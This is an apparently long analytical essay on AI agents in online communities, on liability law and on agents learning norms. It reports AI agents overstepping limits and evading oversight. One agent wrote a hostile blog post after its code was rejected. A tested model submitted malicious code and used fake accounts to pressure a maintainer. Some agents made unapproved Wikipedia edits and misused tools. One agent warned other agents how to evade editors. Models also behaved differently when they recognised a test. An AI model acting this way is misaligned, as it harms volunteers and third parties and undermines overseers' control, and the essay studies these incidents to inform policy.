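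Maintainers leave some simple tasks open so that beginners can learn how the project works. Suppose a maintainer could make a fix in 20 minutes but needs an hour to guide a newcomer through it. Guiding the newcomer takes 40 minutes longer, but if one newcomer in 20 stays and later contributes 100 hours, the project gains an average of five hours of work per newcomer. If an agent makes the fix and the maintainer spends 20 minutes reviewing it, the maintainer saves no time and newcomers have one fewer task to learn from.

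The agent replied that maintainers should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. The agent then published a hostile blog post about Shambaugh and later apologised, as Matt recounts in *Misaligned PRs*.

The agent's argument is better for hard tasks than for easy ones. People who use matplotlib don't care who fixed a bug. If a bug would take a maintainer ten hours to fix and a proposed fix takes one hour to check, agents would save the project time even if only one proposal in five was good. For an easy task, checking the code can take as long as writing it, and most of the benefit is what the contributor learns.

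Code also needs someone to look after it. A maintainer may have to ask a year later why the author chose a method, and by then the agent's operator may have shut it down. Projects can address this without banning AI by requiring a person who understands the code, since an operator can study an agent's work and vouch for it. But operators can claim to understand code they have never read, and they can use the agent to answer a maintainer's questions.

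Shambaugh also faced a public attack. People whose work was rejected could always write angry posts, but doing so took some effort and risked their reputation. An agent can write one after every rejection. Readers may not know whether a bot or a person wrote a post, and Matt mentions a worry that some apparent bots are people pretending.

### Agents that came for something else

A more serious attack on a maintainer occurred during a test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

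The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said the attack would be harmful. A posted request for agents to respect volunteers might therefore do little to stop an agent pursuing another goal. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to predict how they would behave elsewhere.

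Fake accounts are especially effective against volunteer projects, where several people asking for the same change normally suggests that users want it. Limiting each person to one account would make that signal harder to fake, but open-source projects have traditionally accepted help from people who use only a nickname.

In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, announced that it had found activity by agents it believes OpenAI ran. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, summarises the findings:

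| What the agents did | Result |
|---|---|
| Made unapproved edits, almost all of them tests | General readers couldn't see them |
| Changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to fetch data from other sites through it | Wikimedia found no sign that its systems or data were compromised |
| Tried to misuse Etherpad, a public note-taking tool, in the same way | Failed |
| Made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of database queries | May have contributed to a partial outage in May |

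Greig (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* that some agents also left notes about their tasks in Etherpad, though Wikimedia saw no sign that they were coordinating. OpenAI didn't respond to Greig's request for comment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a small German wiki as their own message board.

Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation believed the activity came from OpenAI but had not confirmed it. The foundation was concerned about how much effort it took to investigate and attribute the activity. A volunteer wiki with no security staff might never have noticed it.

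Rules for contributors had little bearing on these agents, which mostly weren't trying to contribute. A ban on AI-written articles doesn't reduce the load on a database, and an operator who doesn't know its agents are on Wikipedia won't apply for approval. The foundation asked AI companies to at least make their agents easy for nonprofit sites to identify, so the sites can choose how to deal with them. Signed requests would allow that, if the companies sign them even when an agent strays from its task.

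### A forum for agents only

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta bought in early 2026, does the opposite and keeps people out. In principle, agents can post there as much as they like without using up volunteers' time. But a website can't easily verify that a participant is a machine, because a person can tell an agent what to post. Gizmodo reports that people direct most of Moltbook's content to some degree.

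What agents post on Moltbook can still affect people elsewhere. After the dispute on Wikipedia, TomWikiAssist warned other agents there about the editors' attempt to stop it, and one agent replied with sympathetic advice. If agents act on such warnings, a method that stops one agent may soon fail on others.

### Bans or registration

Lebleu told 404 Media that Wikipedia had been lucky with TomWikiAssist, because other agents have a reason to hide what they are if admitting it gets them banned. Suppose editors catch 30% of hidden agents. Under a complete ban, an agent that identifies itself loses its account, while one that hides has a 70% chance of keeping it, so the ban removes honest agents first. Registration reverses this incentive if it gives honest agents a reliable way to take part.

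TomWikiAssist could have applied for approval but didn't. Malwarebytes reports that the agent later said it disliked how slow the process was. Registration therefore has to be quick enough that agents will use it, but speeding it up takes more of the volunteers' time or means checking less. Agents can also write the applications, which could create another queue. Wikipedia limits this by expecting operators to be experienced editors in good standing. A good record takes a person months to build, so this requirement also keeps out well-meaning beginners.

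A ban helps overworked reviewers because they can remove AI-written text without proving it wrong, and people willing to follow the rules know not to submit it. Hannah Clover, a prominent editor, told Adair that the new guideline was simple and clear. Lebleu worried about scale, because an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". Nobody knows how many hidden agents edit Wikipedia, so it's unclear whether the ban has reduced the number of agents or made more of them hide.

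Wikipedia already combines the two approaches, with a ban for article text and an approval process for other tasks. This division is sensible because editors can quickly check whether a bot has repaired a broken link, but may need an hour to check whether an article represents its sources fairly. The rules could do more to reward honesty. An administrator could pause an agent that identifies itself and invite its operator to apply for approval, and reserve permanent blocks for agents that hide what they are or ignore warnings.

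Another option is to tag edits by their degree of AI involvement. *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* (Bayer, 2026) describes a plan to add such tags to Wikipedia's existing system for marking edits. According to the plan, editors often hide their use of AI tools to avoid being held responsible for the tools' errors. Tags would help reviewers only if editors could use them without having their work rejected automatically, which is difficult while most AI-written text is banned.

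Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales told AFP that agents can't be trusted to edit articles directly but could alert editors to niche news that people would otherwise miss (*Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). Agents could still send more alerts than editors have time to read, but an unread alert wouldn't put a mistake into an article.

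## Who pays when an agent breaks a rule

When Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist, its operator lost only an account that was a few days old. The agent had nothing of its own to lose, so a penalty works only if it matters to a person or company behind the agent.

### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters someone who cares only about money if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the fine, is at least as large as the gain. Suppose a reseller's agent evades a limit on ticket purchases and makes $100 each time. If investigators catch 5% of these purchases, the fine has to be at least $2,000, because 5% of $2,000 is $100. With a fine of $500, the reseller pays an average of $25 per purchase in fines and keeps $75.

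The calculation assumes that the offender can pay. Fining the agent itself collects nothing, however large the fine. A reseller working through a company with only $300 in the bank is also protected from large fines, since the average cost of cheating can't exceed $15.

It also assumes that investigators can find the offender. If they can trace only one in 50 of the agents they catch to an offender, the chance of punishment falls from 5% to 0.1% and the fine has to rise to $100,000, which few courts would impose for buying extra tickets.

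Bans fail when a new account is cheap. At a 5% detection rate, an account lasts for about 20 purchases, which earn up to $2,000. If a replacement costs $1, a ban barely reduces those earnings.

Catching more offenders is often more practical than raising the fine. If signed requests let a ticket site trace half the purchases to an operator, a $200 fine is enough.

### Who could have prevented the harm

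The law could make the principal, the operator, the developer or the institution that admitted the agent pay.

| Who might pay | What they could have prevented | Whether they can pay | Whether a victim can find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Reckless instructions or loose spending limits | Often only small sums | Yes, if the agent used their account or carried a signed delegation |
| Operator | Poor set-up, missing checks, nobody watching | Anything from a student to a large company | Often only if the agent identifies its operator |
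| Developer | Faults that appear in every copy | Usually, if it is a large AI company | Usually, unless someone has altered an open model |
| Institution | Missing caps, ignored warnings | A big shop can, but a volunteer forum can't | Yes |

NTIA, a US government agency, asked in *Liability Rules and Standards* whether those better able to spot and reduce a risk should bear more of the responsibility. Under that test, responsibility for the same mistake depends on how it happened. If a shopping agent spends $140 on shoes despite a $100 limit, the fault may lie with an operator whose software dropped the limit, a developer whose model failed to follow it, or a shop that hid an instruction on its page.

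A principal can also avoid knowing what an agent does. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who uses AI agents instead of hiring staff, gives them initial instructions and never supervises them. Employers are usually liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, but that rule is harder to apply to AI agents, which are not legal persons. If the founder can escape liability by not supervising the agents, other founders have a reason to do the same.

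Sometimes no single party could have prevented the harm. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that failures can arise between agents from different organisations, outside any one organisation's controls. The marketplace or forum where the agents meet may then be best placed to act, because it can set a limit for all of them.

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect full damages without first having to divide the blame. Suppose an agent does $10,000 of damage, and a court finds the operator 80% at fault and the developer 20%. The victim can collect the full $10,000 from the developer, which then has to recover $8,000 from the operator. If the operator has vanished, the developer loses that $8,000. This protects victims, but companies with money may end up paying for other people's carelessness.

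Making an intermediary pay can also help victims find the right defendant. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers defective products, a distributor can become liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of an injured person's request. An app store that sells agents therefore has a reason to keep good records. Lawmakers could extend this rule to websites that admit agents, though a volunteer forum would probably ban agents rather than risk liability.

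A public register would put less of the burden on websites. The draft AI AGENT Act (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, keep a register of trusted agents. A register wouldn't show who operates an unregistered agent.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, people pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose an approval screen costs an operator 50 cents an order and prevents a $200 loss on one order in 100. It prevents an average of $2 of harm per order, so an operator who leaves it out is negligent. If it prevents that loss on only one order in 1,000, the average falls to 20 cents. An operator who leaves it out then isn't negligent, and the customer bears the $200 loss when an order goes wrong.

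A negligence rule is fair to operators who take care and gives them a reason to do so. But the victim has to prove what a careful operator would have done, which is difficult when the technology is new and the company holds most of the evidence.

Strict liability makes a company pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. In the second example, the operator would pay the $200 and could recover it by charging each customer 20 cents more. The operator would also have a reason to look for a cheaper precaution, or to withdraw the agent if its harm outweighs its value.

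The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has written a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable when those models cause catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. According to the institute's summary, companies and people who only use the models would be exempt. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run or alter it, would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by altered versions.

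If the developer always pays, it may pay for harm it could hardly have prevented, such as harm from an open model whose safeguards a stranger removed. Some developers would respond by not releasing open models, and operators would have less reason to be careful. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute handles these problems better, because it makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable and sets each one's final share by its contribution to the harm.

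A third policy is to protect developers from lawsuits if they are open about safety. The reasoning, explained in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), is that companies with less to fear from courts will disclose more. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill introduced in February, offered this protection to developers that hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill covered disasters such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, and OpenAI supported it, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). This trade looks bad for victims, who would receive nothing for a disaster caused by ordinary carelessness.

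Lawsuits also come after the harm. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that relying on them alone is inadequate for the most advanced AI and "in certain respects perverse", because society depends on developers to discover the risks. A developer that finds a fault and releases the model anyway is probably easier to sue than one that never looked. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work beforehand.

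### Compulsory insurance and deposits

Liability is worth little if the liable person has no money. Many countries solve this for cars by requiring drivers to have insurance, and they could require operators to have it too. The insurer would then pay the victim, and it could charge careless operators more or insist on safeguards such as a spending cap.

Insurance works best when claims are independent. Suppose 1,000 operators each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $5,000 loss. Claims average $50 per operator, so a $60 premium covers them and brings in $60,000. But if a faulty model update makes 400 of their agents fail in the same week, the claims come to $2 million. Insurers also have little history from which to estimate the odds, and they may charge small operators too much or refuse to cover them.

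A deposit is simpler. The operator pays in advance and loses the money if the agent breaks a rule, so nobody has to find the operator or win a lawsuit. But somebody still has to notice the breach. If 5% of breaches are detected, the deposit has to be $2,000 to deter a breach worth $100, the same as the fine.

Honest operators get their deposits back but can't use the money in the meantime. If they could have earned 5% on it, a $2,000 deposit costs them $100 a year. At a 50% detection rate, a $200 deposit is enough, and it costs them $10 a year. Large deposits therefore keep out students and small charities. The holder also needs to be neutral, because a shop that keeps forfeited deposits profits from finding breaches. Deposits suit small, frequent harms such as unused restaurant bookings, but most operators can't cover large, rare harms in advance, so insurance suits those better.

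### The law in December 2026

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it narrow but targeted.

The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it and, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also argue that other people were at fault. If an agent orders ten bicycles that nobody wanted, its operator can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but can argue that no one could have predicted the order. The two arguments are similar, and the second gets easier to make as agents become less predictable. Courts could limit the second argument by asking whether the operator should have foreseen some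 kind of unwanted purchase, rather than this particular order.

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in October 2025 because it concluded that governments were unlikely to agree on it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that the law would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, in some cases, presume that the AI had caused the harm. Without it, a person who sues for negligence depends on national law.

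The EU's new product liability rules fill part of the gap. They cover software, including AI, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence, or if a defect is likely but excessively difficult to prove. A company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of new models may use this defence often.

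These rules leave out many harms that agents cause. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, or the loss of private data. A shopper whose agent overspends by $40 gets nothing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, would also get nothing for the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.

That break-in has revived the argument over a separate liability law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for one in October, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said the Act deals adequately with the risks from autonomous agents. But the Act's fines don't compensate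 victims, so even strict enforcement wouldn't determine who compensates them.

In the US, members of Congress have proposed several liability laws but passed none of them. A draft of the SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, has the broadest liability provision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could presumably sue without showing that the developer wanted the break-in. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

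Other bills address different gaps. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. A company that uses an AI system might have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). Another Senate draft would cover financial and reputational harm, which the EU's product rules omit (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). The draft might help someone like Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post.

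### Legal duties for the agent

All these laws treat the agent as something people make or use, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant as a tool. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey the law, even when a principal orders them not to.

A human employee already has such a duty. A driver whose boss orders a dangerous shortcut can be personally liable for a resulting crash, which gives the driver a reason to refuse. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law on agents and principals developed on the assumption that agents have this duty, partly to stop principals from profiting by pushing harm onto others. Software that does whatever it is told removes this safeguard. In the die-roll experiments, the language models mostly complied when people asked them to cheat.

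A court could avoid giving agents duties by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* objects that this makes judges overlook real differences between people and AI. Actual duties would also make it easier to hold a principal responsible as an employer is, because an employer normally answers only for an employee's own wrongs, and an agent with no duties can't commit a wrong.

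Even if developers can make agents reliably obey the law, this won't prevent every harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. For example, two pricing agents that learn not to undercut each other may keep prices high without breaking the law.

### Agents that own property

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that some future AI systems, very capable ones with goals of their own, should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. If people can shut such a system down at will, and it can harm them, each side has a reason to strike first, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Enforceable contracts would let both sides profit from continued trade, giving each a reason not to attack. Property would also give the AI something to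 lose, so the threat of a fine could deter it.

The main objection is that people would use an agent's legal standing to escape their own liability. Suppose a company gives an agent $5,000 and its riskiest work, and the agent causes $80,000 of damage. If only the agent is liable, its victims lose $75,000 and the company loses $5,000. Business owners can already limit their losses by setting up a company with few assets, and creating an agent could be much quicker.

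One reply is that an agent can have duties without having its own money. Its principal would then be responsible for its breaches and would find it harder to escape liability. If an agent does own property, the law could also hold the people behind it liable, or require enough insurance to cover the harm it might do. When owners use a company as a front, courts can disregard the company and hold the owners liable. Courts could treat an agent the same way, but victims would have to sue first, and the money might be gone by then.

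Under those conditions, letting an agent own property adds little protection for victims who can sue a solvent operator. It could matter more if an agent kept running after its operator was gone, paying for its servers with money it earned. A court might then have nothing to seize except the agent's own funds.

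## One set of rules or two

O'Keefe and colleagues would hold AI agents to the same laws as people, while regulators of stock exchanges and driverless cars have added duties that apply only to machines. Both approaches have good arguments for them, and the better choice depends on the rule.

### The case for shared rules

A restaurant loses the same amount of money when a booked table stays empty, whether a person or an AI agent made the booking. A rule against causing that loss can therefore apply to both, and the restaurant doesn't have to find out which one booked.

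Extra burdens on agents also fall on the people who use them. Suppose a clinic makes agents wait an hour before booking, so that people who phone get the first choice of appointments. The rule disadvantages not only a busy patient who uses an agent to save time, but also a deaf patient who uses one because they can't phone.

Separate rules give people a reason to disguise themselves or their agents too. If the clinic makes agents wait, some operators will have theirs pass for patients, and the delay will affect only the honest operators. If agents got better terms, people would pose as agents, much as they already post through agents on Moltbook.

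Many actions are also partly human and partly automated. If an agent finds the appointment and the patient confirms the booking, the clinic has to decide whether the rule for people or the rule for agents applies. A clinic has no equivalent of the flag that European trading firms put on algorithmic orders.

### The case for separate rules

The same rule can have very different effects when agents use it instead of people. Some shops promise to refund the difference if a customer finds a lower price within 30 days. Suppose 2% of customers claim $10 each, so the promise costs the shop 20 cents a sale. If agents check rival prices every day and 60% of customers claim, the promise costs $6 a sale, and the shop will probably withdraw it. Customers who never used an agent then lose the refund as well. Comparing the harm done by one person with the harm done by one agent would miss this problem,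 because each claim still costs the shop $10.

Human limits can also make rules cruder than they need to be. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats many rules as compromises that save people the effort of working out what everyone affected would agree to. Agents could do more of that work, for example by recognising when a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles no longer serves its purpose because the emergency is over. But drivers who see driverless cars ignore the sign may conclude that nobody has to obey it.

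### A test based on human limits

The case for separate rules applies only where a rule relies on a human limit that agents don't have. A ban on inventing a rival bidder doesn't rely on such a limit, so it can stay the same for people and agents.

Voting relies on people being unable to copy themselves. Agents can be copied easily, so they shouldn't have votes of their own. An agent could still deliver its principal's vote if the organiser checks that each person votes once. Voting also takes some effort, which keeps out people who don't care about the result. Suppose a residents' association has 1,000 members, and 100 of them vote on a new bicycle shed, 60 for and 40 against. If agents vote for the other 900 by guessing their views, and the guesses split 45% for and 55% against, the shed loses 465 to 535. The association could prevent this by letting agents deliver only choices that their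 principals have made.

Public elections need stricter rules. A secret ballot protects voters partly because they can't easily prove how they voted, and an agent that records its actions could give a vote buyer that proof.

Queues rely on the fact that waiting is tedious and a person can only be in one place at a time. Suppose 2,000 people join an online queue for 1,000 concert tickets and the seller puts them in random order, so each has a one-in-two chance. If agents can do the waiting, another 18,000 people who only mildly want to go may join, which would cut a keen fan's chance to one in 20. The ban on pushing in still makes sense for agents, but waiting no longer shows who wants a ticket most. A deposit would put off the least interested people, but also people who are short of money.

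Free trials rely on it being hard for one person to pose as several. An agent could open a new account every month and get a free year, so a company has good reason to allow only one trial per person. Companies also profit from customers who forget to cancel. Agents don't forget, but that is hardly a reason to ban them from cancelling. The test can identify the limit behind a rule, but someone still has to decide whether relying on that limit is fair.

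A limit of one vote or one free trial per person can apply to everybody, whether or not they use an agent. Where a shared rule like this is possible, it is usually better than a separate rule for agents because it gives agents no reason to pose as people. It does require proof that each participant is a different person, which not everyone can easily provide. A separate rule makes more sense when people couldn't follow the one agents are given, as with California's two-minute deadline for directing driverless cars away from a fire.

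The test has weaknesses. Institutions may not notice that a rule relies on a human limit until agents have caused trouble. People's limits also vary, and some people already pay others to queue for them. Rules can rely on a useful human trait that agents lack, such as the reluctance to cheat for someone else that people showed in the die-roll experiments.

### Full and partial separation

Instead of changing rules one at a time, people could give agents their own markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much it and the outside economy affect each other.

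A sealed sandbox would protect people from a crash among agents, but it would be useless, because an agent that can't pay for anything outside can't book its user a holiday. At the other extreme, agents take part in the existing economy. Under partial separation, agents might have their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. If two agents' users wanted the same hotel room, the agent that gave way could earn some of this currency and spend it on something its user wanted more. In a crash, the controls would slow the spread of losses, though anyone holding the currency would still lose money.

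A road authority can reserve a lane for driverless cars on its own, but no single participant controls how permeable an economy is. Suppose ten hotels agree to deal with agents only through a separate market with spending caps. If an eleventh hotel accepts bookings directly from agents, it will take business from the others, and they will be tempted to do the same. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people coordinate to prevent it.

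Contests are simpler because one organiser sets the rules. Chess sites forbid players from using engines (programs that play far better than any human) in ordinary games, but let engines play under labelled accounts. People come to test themselves against other people, so a disguised engine spoils the game even if it plays well.

The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, admits both people and AI. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. Admitting both suits a contest that aims to produce good forecasts, and it gives people less reason to hide their use of AI. But people may stop entering if they can't win. A separate prize for the best human might keep them interested, but the organisers would then have to check who had used AI.

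An institution's purpose therefore matters more than the agents' capability. A support group for bereaved parents has the same reason to keep agents out as a chess site does, while a market for used bicycles can admit them, as the Metaculus Cup does.

### Agents that learn and enforce norms

Whether people and AI agents share one set of rules or have separate ones, the rules have to be put into words, and many norms never are. The economist Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues in *Alignment is social* that a person placed in any human community could work out its norms by observation, and that AI needs this general ability more than a fixed list of values.

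In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell call this ability normative competence. They define it as detecting social sanctions, working out which behaviour caused them and adjusting future behaviour. Normative compliance means following a community's rules even when breaking them would probably go unpunished. An agent that is competent but not compliant might just be good at breaking rules without getting caught.

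The essay gives the example of an agent that chooses a retailer's suppliers by price, quality and reliability. A local official urges it to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The retailer's instructions don't cover this, and no instructions could cover every such case. Laws leave gaps too, because legislators have to write them in general terms.

Hadfield and colleagues also want agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with companies that break the law. Suppose half of a supplier's customers would leave if it ignored a court order. If agents that consider only price came to do 80% of the buying, the supplier would lose 10% of its business and have much less reason to obey.

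Enforcement by agents could also go badly wrong. A false rumour could make thousands of agents boycott an innocent company within minutes. The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post was in effect punishing someone for a decision it objected to. The essay argues that agents should punish only what the community treats as wrong. It proposes new institutions, run by bodies such as citizens' assemblies or juries, to set standards and answer agents' questions about unclear cases. But matplotlib already had a clear rule, and the agent disputed it, so these institutions would help only if agents accepted their answers.

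### What seemingly pointless rules reveal

A newcomer to a group needs to know what its norms are and whether the group enforces them. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that "silly rules" help newcomers judge enforcement. Breaking a silly rule causes no direct material harm, although the rule may matter a great deal to the group. For example, Awá men in Brazil put dark feathers on their arrows, and others mock the one man who uses bright ones.

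Suppose a newcomer thinks it equally likely that 70% or 30% of a group's members punish breaches. Seeing one member punish a breach raises the probability that the group is the stricter one from 50% to 70%. If the group also has nine silly rules for every important one, the newcomer might see ten breaches in the same time, nine of which do no material harm. Each punished breach multiplies the odds that the group is the stricter one by 7/3, and each unpunished breach divides them by 7/3. If members punish seven of the ten, the odds become (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

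In the paper's simulations, members could leave a group if they expected too little enforcement. When silly rules reduced members' payoffs only slightly, groups with many of them survived false alarms better and broke up sooner when enforcement really had become too weak. But when each show of willingness to punish reduced a member's payoff by 2% of the value of an enforced important rule, groups with the most silly rules quickly collapsed. With 19 silly interactions for every important one, these reductions add up to 40% of that value.

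*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes another benefit of silly rules, found in a simulation of agents that learn by trial and error. Enforcing a silly rule gave the agents practice, which made them better at enforcing important rules.

A forum could use the same effect by removing every post without a subject tag. New agents would then have many harmless chances to see that the moderators are active. This helps only if agents learn from what happens to others, which current models do poorly.

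### Whether current models can read a norm

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put AI newcomers into simulated places such as cafés and shops, where everyone had errands to do. Each newcomer had 200 steps to discover a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as queueing in a zigzag. A red X marked anyone who broke it. The researchers then measured how often the newcomer completed new errands without ever breaking the rule.

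| Newcomer | All 50 rules | The 16 queueing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule in advance | 90.7% | 91.7% |

People reached 88% on a sample of 25 rules, but that figure counts only the best performer on each rule.

The models learned mostly from their own penalties, less from other characters' penalties and hardly at all from seeing others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It saw other characters break this imaginary rule 173 times without a penalty, but changed its mind only after receiving a penalty itself. If a thousand such agents enter a community and don't share what they learn, they may break each rule a thousand times. Newer models may do better, but for now, posting local rules where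 agents can read them is much safer.

Agents can also copy quirks that aren't norms. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joined AI agents that were discussing exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". A newcomer that could only look back at past discussions rarely learned the rule. Adding a second model to edit its messages helped, but the edited messages also imitated quirks that nobody enforced. They did so even when the quirks used up words under a strict limit, whereas children copy pointless actions less when doing so has a downside.

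Li and colleagues found less blind copying. They gave all the other characters a meaningless habit, and GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the rule. But they tested only eight rules that the model had already mastered, and a red X is much easier to interpret than a refusal to reply. The newcomer in Wynn and colleagues' experiment also ran on a small model, though some of the editing models were much larger.

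### When agents shape the norms they learn

An agent can learn what people expect only if the behaviour it sees reflects their expectations. If most of a restaurant's bookings come from agents that cancel at the last minute, a new agent may learn that late cancellation is normal.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents repeatedly paired up and described the same abstract shape. When one member in eight was an agent, the group's final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups. They were 23% less alike when a third of the members were agents, and 15% less alike when half were. Agreement recovered when agents made up three-quarters of the group, but the shared description was the agents'. About 80% of expressions in the human-led groups compared the shape to something real, such as a rabbit, while only 5%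 did in the agent-led groups, where most listed triangles and squares.

The agents had more influence partly because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. People might defend a rule of conduct more firmly than a way of describing a shape.

People and agents may not agree on a norm at all. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one partner described a figure and the other had to pick it out. By the end, pairs of people were right 93% of the time and pairs of AI agents 99%, but mixed pairs only about 70%. Instructing the AI to write more like a person helped, but didn't close the gap.

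An operator could also use agents to change a norm deliberately. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that groups of agents settled on a shared name without central direction. A large enough minority that always used another name could then convert the rest. The experiment used older models and no people, but a company with many agents on one forum might try something similar.

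Agents could also keep old norms alive. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on children's stories might pick up parenting norms that have gone out of fashion. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a related problem, in which personal assistants learn their users' values with a delay and pull users back towards their older views. In the simplest case of their equations, when conditions change at a steady speed, people's values lag behind by:

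(v/w) × (1 + a/r)

Here v is the speed of change, w is how quickly people learn from experience, a is the strength of the assistant's pull and r is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. Without an assistant, the lag is v/w. If a is 0.2, the lag is five times as long when r is 0.05 and 1.4 times as long when r is 0.5. The model assumes that assistants pull on people's values, so it explains how norms could get stuck but not how likely that is.

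Letting agents learn norms by observation is safest where people are a clear majority and correct agents' mistakes. Where agents are the majority, their behaviour is poor evidence of what people want, so people need to decide on the norm and write it down. A restaurant that gets most of its bookings from agents, for example, would have to publish a cancellation deadline, which could be the same for people and agents.
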